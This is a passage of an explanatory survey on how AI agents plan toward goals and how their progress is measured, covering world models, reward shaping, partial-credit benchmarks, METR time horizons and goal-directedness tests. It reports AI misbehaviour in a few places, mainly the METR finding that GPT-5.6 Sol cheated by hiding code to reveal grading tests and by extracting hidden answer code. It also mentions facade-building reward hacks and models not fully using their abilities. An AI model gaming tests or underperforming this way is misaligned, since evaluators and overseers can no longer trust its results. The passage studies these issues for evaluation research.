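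For example, bottle A contains 80 percent juice and bottle B 30 percent, and the goal is 5 litres at 50 percent. The action "pour from A" would help, but its amount a is unknown. Finding a becomes the subgoal, and the goal itself supplies the equation:

0.8a + 0.3(5 − a) = 2.5, so a = 2

The plan is to pour 2 litres from A and 3 from B. A search that tried amounts one at a time might never find the exact combination, especially when several liquids each appear in more than one bottle.

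Li and Kingsford turned this method into a prompt called MEDAKA. It instructs the model to work through the differences one by one, calculate every amount before acting, and write out what every vessel contains after each pour. They tested seven models on 189 liquid-mixing problems, with three attempts at each. They compared MEDAKA with two baselines, a prompt for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and AoT+, which encouraged the model to search and backtrack in its written answer. The table shows the percentage of correct plans for four of the models.

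| Model | Step-by-step | AoT+ | Means-ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 71.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 17.6 | 40.6 |

In the 53 hardest problems, the liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel, and the plan had to include the right mixture for that vessel too. Claude's success rate on these problems rose from 33.3 percent with step-by-step reasoning to 87.4 percent with the means-ends prompt. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the means-ends prompt than with AoT+, and the small open models barely improved.

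The means-ends prompt typically used about two to four times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning, but extra attempts alone do not explain Claude's gain. Claude reached only 86.8 percent even when Li and Kingsford counted a problem as solved if any of three step-by-step attempts succeeded. With the means-ends prompt, it scored 90.5 percent when they removed the state tracking and 91.0 percent when they removed the subgoals, so either half of the prompt alone provided most of the benefit.

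The study ran the models with their built-in reasoning modes off to isolate the effect of the prompt. It therefore shows that this structure helps a model that would otherwise reason less. A model with its reasoning mode on might already work in a similar way.

### Checking each step against the environment

MEDAKA produces a complete plan in advance. Web pages and laboratory simulators can respond unexpectedly, so an agent using them needs to check whether each step worked. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans a chain of conditions to meet instead of actions to take. In a text-based science simulator, seven conditions covered the task of boiling water, which took 36 actions in the simulator's reference solution.

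The agent then works through the chain. It calls the language model to choose an action meant to make the next condition true, then makes a separate call, the validator, to judge from the environment's response whether the condition now holds. If it does not, the agent tries another action. After a set number of failures, the agent keeps what it has achieved and writes a new chain of conditions from there to the goal. If one action satisfies several conditions, the agent skips ahead.

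Jeong and colleagues compared this process with other methods that require no extra training.

| Benchmark | Task | Best other method | State-Centric Decision Process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip that meets every constraint (% of plans) | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| AssistantBench | Answer open-ended questions from the web (accuracy, %) | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out experiments in a text simulator (average score) | 47.9 | 59.2 |
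| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several articles (exact answers, %) | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| MuSiQue | Combine facts in longer chains (exact answers, %) | 34.2 | 41.4 |

The fairest comparison is on ScienceWorld, because every method used GPT-4. The lead over the best competing method grew from 2 points on short tasks to 6 on medium ones and 16 on long ones, as one would expect if checking stops errors from accumulating. In TravelPlanner, the language model chose only from options that already met the constraints, so the filter that removed the others contributed to the result.

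The validator seems to be the most important part. Jeong and colleagues estimate that the ScienceWorld score would fall from 59.2 to 15.7 if the agent accepted every step as successful, although they obtained that figure partly by rescaling other results. But the validator is itself a language model and makes mistakes, so an agent can reach the end of its chain of conditions and stop with the wrong answer. The validator's judgement that the goal had been reached matched the correctness of the final answer 79 percent of the time on HotpotQA and 60 percent on MuSiQue.

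### Subgoals for a trained controller

Using a language model to choose every movement in a video game is slow and takes a lot of compute. A faster network can control the movements while the language model sets subgoals. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player can earn 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, and sees only a small part of the map.

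Before play, a large language model reads part of the game's code and the paper that describes the game, then builds a graph of the dependencies between subgoals. Making a wooden sword, for example, requires collecting wood and placing a table. During play, one language model drafts several plans of three subgoals each, a second ranks and criticises them, and a third revises the best one if necessary. The controller is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is the current plan. It learns by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward the first time it completes each subgoal in a plan. The graph also records how often the controller completes each subgoal, so the planners can start with those it completes most reliably.

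After a million training steps, Fan and colleagues' system scored 17.6 percent on a measure that averages success across all 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones. The best other method with language-model guidance scored 14.3 percent, and the best method without a language model scored 14.9. After five million steps, the system scored 29.6 percent and its closest competitor 27.7, while human experts score 50.5. Guidance seems to have sped up learning more than it raised the level the controller had reached by five million steps.

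Most of the benefit depended on knowing the game in advance. Without the information from the paper and code, the score after a million steps fell to 13.1, below the best method that used no language model. General knowledge about swords and tables was not enough, because planners relying on it could propose subgoals that the game's rules did not allow.

### Planning in a learned world model

A system can also learn the rules from experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a forward model as one that predicts what follows an action. A planner can use this model to compare actions for any goal that can be expressed in the model's terms.

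Many recent forward models do not predict images pixel by pixel. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called a latent state, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An agent uses it in a loop:

1. Encode the present image as z₀ and an image of the goal as z_goal.
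2. Sample many sequences of H actions and predict the latent states ẑ₁, …, ẑ_H that each would produce.
3. Score each sequence by how close its predicted states come to the goal, for example with cost = (1/H) · Σ ‖ẑₖ − z_goal‖².
4. Keep the best sequences, sample new ones similar to them, and repeat a few times.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, look at the result, and start again.

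Replanning after each action limits the damage from a bad prediction. But the method needs a picture of the goal, which users rarely have, and it plans only H steps ahead. A robot in a maze may have to move away from the exit to reach it, so choosing the actions whose predicted result looks most like the picture of the exit may lead it to a dead end.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called LAGO. Its predictor has a second mode that takes the present latent state, a written instruction and a fraction ρ, and predicts the latent state the agent should reach after completing that fraction of the task. It learns this from recorded demonstrations. In a 21-frame recording, for example, frame 10 is the target for an agent at frame 0 when ρ = 0.5. At each step of a new task, LAGO predicts five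 subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and searches for actions whose results pass close to them. The search scores a path only by how close it gets to each subgoal at its nearest point, so the path can bend around obstacles between subgoals.

Barbeau and colleagues compared LAGO with a policy trained to imitate the actions in the same demonstrations. They tested both in Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water ends the attempt and difficulty is the distance to the goal. At difficulty 10, LAGO reached the goal in 84 percent of attempts and the imitator in 30 percent. The imitator's success rate fell from 90 percent on the shortest routes to 1 percent on the longest. LAGO failed when it used a single subgoal, so it needed the intermediate ones.

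In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, however, the imitator did better than LAGO at the two longest distances, with success rates of 45 and 40 percent compared with 29 and 11 percent. Barbeau and colleagues suggest that the forward model poorly predicts what happens when the gripper grasps the cube. An imitator can copy a successful grasp without making that prediction.

The researchers also replaced LAGO's predicted subgoals in Kingdom with correct ones, calculated from the shortest path. This improved results on longer routes, and they conclude that the subgoals are the main weakness there. But even with correct subgoals, success fell from 76 percent at difficulty 14 to 39 percent at difficulty 18, so better subgoals alone would not have solved the longest routes.

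### When latent distance does not measure progress

The planning loop assumes that two latent states are close together when the situations they represent are close in the way that matters for the goal. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found a case where this assumption fails almost completely. A JEPA design that succeeded 98 percent of the time at pushing one large block succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials after they trained it on scenes in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone.

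The encoder had stopped representing the disc and the objects. A classifier trained to find the disc from the latent state was no more accurate than one that always guessed the average position. The training objective rewarded latent states that were easy to predict. Random actions changed only 0.37 percent of the image per step, so the encoder could produce such states while ignoring everything that moved. Every sequence of actions then led to nearly the same predicted state, so the planner had no basis for choosing between them.

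Strohm and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss during training. A small extra network h has to work out which action the agent took from two successive latent states:

loss = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

The encoder can lower this loss only by keeping information about what the action changed. Overall success rose from 0.3 to 35 percent, mostly because the model now completed 99 percent of the tasks that only required moving the disc to a zone. It completed 24 percent of the medium pushing tasks, but always moving in one well-chosen direction would have solved 20 percent of those. The hard pushing tasks are better evidence of steering toward the goal, because the model completed 16 percent of them and moving in a fixed direction would have solved none.

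Strohm and colleagues then trained a small network to convert a sentence into a goal state for the planner. Given a sentence such as "The red object is at the green zone", the system completed 84 percent of the movement tasks, compared with 100 percent when given a picture of the goal. To test whether the system followed the words, they swapped the positions of the named zone and one of another colour, which put the wrong zone where targets usually appear. In all 300 trials, the disc ended closer to the named zone than to the other one.

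When given a single sentence, the system succeeded in only 4 percent of the medium and hard pushing tasks. Success rose to 25 percent when the system received three sentences in turn, telling it to move behind the object, push it halfway, and finish. With pictures of the same three stages, it reached 62 percent on medium tasks and 55 percent on hard ones. The forward model was the same in each case, so much of the difficulty came from aiming at a goal too far away for the model to predict. When the sentences used nouns that had not appeared in training, success fell to 9 percent on medium tasks and 6 percent on hard ones.

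### A model that learns goals from video

LAGO's forward model requires recordings that include the agent's actions, and such recordings are scarcer than ordinary video. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), a report by the robotics company Pantograph on its own system, describes a way to learn mostly from video without recorded actions. The model learns a value function from the video through hindsight relabelling, which treats later frames as goals for earlier ones. It then learns what to do from a smaller set of recordings with actions. A user specifies a goal with a picture, such as an image of a house with a finished wooden floor.

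The company Pantograph says its 4-billion-parameter model can fight, search for particular objects, and build structures from goal pictures it never saw in training. The model works only in Minecraft. The report also has a section on reward hacking. A model given a picture as its goal could hack its reward by building a wall that looks complete from the front but has nothing behind it.

### Does an agent need a separate world model?

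The table compares how these systems divide the work.

| System | What represents the goal | What predicts consequences | What chooses the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemPlan | A condition in a PDDL file | Written rules | A classical planner |
| MEDAKA | The target contents of each vessel | The language model's written calculations | The language model |
| State-Centric Decision Process | A chain of conditions in words | The language model, when it plans the chain | The language model, with a validator |
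| Fan and colleagues' system | Three subgoals in words | A graph of which subgoals depend on which | A trained controller |
| LAGO | Five predicted latent states | A learned forward model | A search over action sequences |
| Pantograph's model | A picture | A learned value function | A goal-conditioned policy |

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that capable agents will need learned world models, and his company AMI Labs is trying to build them. The AI news publication Transformer quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He argues that JEPA can ignore irrelevant detail because it predicts compressed states. An agent with such a model could compare possible actions before taking one, which should reduce the trial and error it needs. It could also plan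 at several levels, breaking an aim such as entering a new market into steps and then into smaller steps.

The experiments of Strohm and colleagues complicate the first part of this argument. Their original model did ignore detail, including the objects it had to move. A compressed representation is useful for planning only if training favors keeping the information the goal depends on.

The main reply to LeCun is that language models already carry out many long, complicated tasks without human supervision and that, according to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working. The GPT-5.1 agent that completed 98.5 percent of the ALFWorld tasks had no separate world model, but it may have had one in its parameters, since the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent contains a world model in some form. Zhu explains how a language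 model could learn one from text. Documents describe situations, actions and results in many orders, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting an action from a situation and sometimes a result from an action.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a world model learned mainly from text is accurate enough, particularly for physical tasks. Pantograph points out that most text is not a record of an agent interacting with an environment. The experiments on latent planning do not settle this, because neither Barbeau and colleagues nor Strohm and colleagues compared their systems with a current language-model agent on the same tasks. They also tested their systems only in simulators, on routes and movements far simpler than most human work. Outside simulators, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command, including objects it had not seen before,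 but Transformer describes planning with such models as still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

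## How progress toward a goal is measured

Strohm and colleagues' first world model failed because its measure of distance to the goal ignored the objects it had to move. A measure of progress can mislead even when an agent has complete information about the current state and the rules. Developers use such measures to guide search and training, and evaluators use them to compare agents that have not finished a task.

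| Measure | What it records | What someone has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final success | Whether the end state meets the goal | How to recognise the goal |
| Share of subgoals met | How many conditions on a list are true | Which conditions belong on the list, and how much each counts |
| Remaining distance | The fewest actions that still lead to the goal | The rules of the world, and the best route through it |
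| Change in the probability of success | How much an action raises or lowers the chance of reaching the goal | How the world will respond, and how the agent will act later |

Final success is the measure least open to dispute, but it gives a zero both to an agent that buys a train ticket for the wrong day and to one that never finds the booking page. It also doesn't show how much of its ability an agent used. The other measures distinguish between failures, but they require more knowledge.

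### Three blocks

Gerald Sussman described a Blocksworld puzzle on which these measures give different results. Block C starts on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can only move a block that has nothing on top of it. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

The goal has two conditions, "A on B" and "B on C", and the agent can meet the second immediately by putting B on C. But C is still on A, so the agent will have to take the tower apart to move A. The table compares this move with the correct one. The last column is the discounted value γᵈ, where d is the number of moves left and γ = 0.9.

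| State | Conditions met | Moves left | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 of 2 | 3 | 0.729 |
| B moved onto C | 1 of 2 | 4 | 0.656 |
| C moved to the table | 0 of 2 | 2 | 0.810 |
| C moved to the table, then B onto C | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Goal | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.000 |

Counting subgoals credits the wrong move with half the goal and the right move with no progress, while distance and value rank the two moves correctly. Starting with the other condition does not help. If the agent moves C to the table and then A onto B, it meets "A on B", but B is now stuck under A. The goal is still three moves away, as it was at the start. Planning programs of the early 1970s often finished one subgoal before starting the next, so they could not find the three-move solution whichever subgoal they started with.

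Finding the exact remaining distance requires solving the problem, so classical planners estimate it. An estimate that assumes actions never make a condition false gives 3 for the start, 3 after B moves onto C, and 2 after C moves to the table. The second figure is too low because B will have to leave C and come back, but the estimate is still lowest after the right move.

The value can also be read as a probability. If every move carries a 10 percent risk of ending the attempt, a perfect player who needs d more moves has a 0.9ᵈ chance of finishing, and putting B on C lowers that chance from 73 to 66 percent. Without that risk, a perfect player with unlimited moves is certain to finish from every state, so the probability is always 1 and no move counts as progress. Progress measured this way therefore depends on who makes the later moves.

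### Paying an agent for progress

An agent that gets a reward only at the end may try for a long time before earning one. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, but these can change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress toward the goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

The same thing can happen with the blocks. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it makes one of the two conditions true and another 1 for completing the tower, which ends the attempt. Rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per move. The direct solution earns

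0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52

An agent that puts B on C, takes it off again and repeats this forever earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Under these rewards, the best policy never builds the tower.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. A developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

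F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is the number of conditions met, putting B on C now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Taking it off earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one move later, so the rewards for the loop add up to zero.

This works for any potential because the added rewards cancel along the way. Over an attempt of T steps,

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

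If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. Subtracting the same amount from every attempt can't change which policy is best. But if a developer cuts attempts off after a fixed number of steps and leaves the last potential in place, an agent can gain reward by stopping near the goal without reaching it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless more is known about the environment. (Rescaling all rewards is harmless.) They showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals, so a developer can still reward subgoals, as long as the agent loses that reward when it undoes one.

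The guarantee holds even for a misleading potential, such as the number of conditions met in the block puzzle. Wiewiora helps explain why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which proves that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action values include the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. A bad guess lengthens training, since the agent has to learn that putting B on C was a mistake.

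Fan and colleagues used a different safeguard when they trained their controller for Crafter. They rewarded each subgoal in a plan only once. This removes the loop but does not always preserve the best policy. In the block puzzle with γ = 0.5, the direct solution has a return of 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. An agent that first puts B on C, then undoes this and builds the tower properly, gets 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = 1.125.

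### Scoring each step of a solution

An outcome reward model judges a language model's finished answer, and a process reward model judges each step of its written reasoning. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), both are usually trained as classifiers to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. But a correct step may bring the model no closer to an answer, as when it restates the question or writes a true equation that the solution doesn't use.

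Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer:

progress = P(correct after the step) − P(correct before the step)

Both probabilities assume that a particular model, called the prover, completes the solution. One way to estimate them is to have the prover finish the solution many times from each point. If it succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts before the step and 50 of 100 after it, the step scores 0.3.

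If the prover stays the same and its probabilities are exact, the scores have the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1. The scores for a complete solution then add up to its final result, 1 or 0, minus the prover's initial chance of success, so a long solution with many small advances can't have a higher total score than a short one that reaches the same answer. But a learned process reward model only approximates these probabilities, and training can exploit its errors.

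Setlur and colleagues argue that the prover should differ from the model whose steps it scores. The block puzzle shows how much this choice matters when each attempt is limited to three moves and the prover either makes random legal moves or plays perfectly.

| Prover | Chance at the start | After C moves to the table | After B moves onto C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1/54 | 1/18 | 0 |
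| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the perfect prover, the mistake gets a large penalty, but the right move scores zero because the prover would have succeeded without it. With the random prover, the right move scores 0.037. On a longer problem, though, the random prover would almost never succeed, so all its scores would be close to zero. A useful prover has to succeed often enough to provide a signal, but not so easily that it can recover from every bad step.

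Setlur and colleagues trained networks called process advantage verifiers to predict progress, then used them to guide a search over possible solutions. This search was more than 8 percent more accurate than one guided by outcome reward models, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. They also report that the method improves exploration during reinforcement learning.

Those results are for reasoning problems. Progress is harder to estimate for agents because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone to see what else might have happened, whereas a researcher can restart a half-written proof 100 times. Simulators avoid this problem where they exist. A validator like the one Jeong and colleagues used can judge progress without restarts, but it makes mistakes, and training an agent to satisfy it would also reward answers it wrongly accepts.

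### Partial credit

Evaluators face a similar choice when an agent leaves a task incomplete. Let sᵢ be the share of available credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, defines two scores over N tasks:

- partial score = 100 · Σ sᵢ / N
- full completion = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

A progress rate is the share of subgoals met, recorded after each action during an attempt. In the block puzzle, it would be 50 percent after the wrong first move and 0 percent after the right one. If the evaluator reports the highest rate reached so far, the score also won't show when a later action undoes a subgoal.

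*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) uses both scores to evaluate agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, respond to a new message that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

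A program checks the final state against a list of checkpoints, on average about 27 per task, in no fixed order. Yuan and colleagues give partial credit because under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that does nothing useful would get the same score as one that misses only a final check. When a program can't check something, such as whether an email is appropriate, another model answers yes-or-no questions about it. These judgements account for 11.5 percent of the total score.

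The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8 percent of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6 percent of tasks. On the tasks it did not complete, it must therefore have earned an average of

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43 percent

The gap between full-completion and partial scores grew with the length of the task. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. Such a gap is expected when a task has many checkpoints. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.95 would earn 95 percent partial credit on average but complete only about a quarter of its tasks.

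The agents usually handled individual actions well. They failed because they dropped a constraint, missed a message that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. An agent that makes one of these mistakes may miss only a few checkpoints. But if it submits an expense claim with the wrong amount, the user may be worse off than if it had submitted nothing. A partial score is most informative when a person can easily finish the remaining work.

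OpenAI later reported a partial-credit score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 for another model. The closest comparison in the original study is 54.8 percent, not 20.6 percent. Partial-credit scores may also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent*, for example, used an August 2026 release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that can run offline.

The choice of checkpoints also affects what counts as success. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the stops, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. They looked for such loopholes by reading the tasks, having coding agents try to break the tests, and inspecting agents' attempts. They also looked for tests that rejected acceptable answers over harmless formatting differences. Two people independently completed each task to check that it was possible and that the scoring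 was balanced.

### How a time horizon works

A partial score measures how far an agent gets on one set of tasks. A time horizon measures how long a task can be before the agent usually fails. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known version, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
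2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on its time and tokens.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50 percent horizon, it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h / t)))

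where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80 percent gives

80 percent horizon = h / 2^(1.39 / b)

METR originally put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. These numbers imply a slope of b ≈ 0.56. If GPT-5's success had fallen twice as steeply with task length, with the same 50 percent horizon, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 59 minutes. The gap between the two horizons is wider when success declines more gradually.

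The same curve would put GPT-5's 99 percent horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent threshold doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher thresholds. Even if horizons grow at similar rates, the 99 percent horizon would still be far shorter than the 50 percent one.

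A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50 percent horizon. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long a model works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

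### Uncertain horizons

To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit lay. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task set contains few very long tasks, and that the figures for how long these take humans are more often guesses. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours with this task set as unreliable.

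The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter horizons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The revision made the trend across models steeper, although the models had not changed.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold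 increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range.

### When the model cheats

The human time and the fitted curve both matter less if a model succeeds by cheating. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

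| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This gives credit only for solutions obtained by permitted means, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting these attempts as successes measures how often the model got a passing result, whether or not it cheated.

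METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI shared that the model was not far beyond its strongest competitors. METR also notes that a task's wording and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

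The cheating was reward hacking, because the task was to write working software and the hidden tests were only a proxy for that goal.

### Longer and less tidy work

METR chose tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of what people do at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, and METR acknowledges, that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

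*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of METR's measurements. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning gets less feedback on such tasks because no program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

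For goals with no end point, METR has proposed an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. *METR introduces a new metric*, in The Decoder, describes a first test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. Six models each had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains turned out to be noise, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 percent. The estimate of what people spent is very uncertain because it comes from two contributors' recollections and a language model's estimates.

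Developers can also measure success on work they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these and similar figures that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but OpenAI's figures show large differences between kinds of task that a single horizon can hide. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

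## Tests of whether agents use their abilities and keep their goal

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35 percent of the tasks that involved launching a training run. That figure doesn't show whether they lacked the ability to do the rest or had it and didn't use it. An agent can fail at a hard task while using all its ability, or succeed at an easy one while using little of it. A success rate depends on both an agent's ability and how fully it applies that ability to the goal, so it can't measure goal-directedness by itself.

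### Correcting for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its resources and abilities for the goal it has been given. Their score is

goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (achievable − random)

"Achieved" is the agent's average result, and "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random. "Achievable" is the average result the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluators underestimated the agent's abilities.

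Suppose two agents each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Random | Achievable | Achieved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measures blocks perfectly | 15 cm | 17.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 |
| Measures blocks poorly | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 / 1 = 1 |

The first agent builds the taller tower, but the second has the higher goal-directedness score.

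No one can observe the achievable result directly, so Everitt and colleagues infer it from simpler tasks. In their version of the tower task, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10 percent of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues tell the agent that repeated measurements give a better estimate. If two blocks are of similar height, such as 9 cm and 9.5 cm, an agent that measures each once will rank them wrongly about 35 percent of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this to about 6 percent.

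In a separate test, the agent only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of the same size to the true heights in the tower task and picks the two blocks that appear tallest. The achievable height is the average height of 10,000 simulated towers.

Three other tasks work in a similar way. In the first, the agent knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. The simpler tests measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it works out their heights, and whether it can pick the best one. The second task also requires the agent to build the towers. Each action has a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and a random passage from Wikipedia interrupts the agent 20 percent of the time. The third task combines all of this with unknown heights.

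### Too few measurements

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They fell slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but those shortfalls could have been due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a tower that was not the best possible without taking any more. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text in the larger task did not explain the drop.

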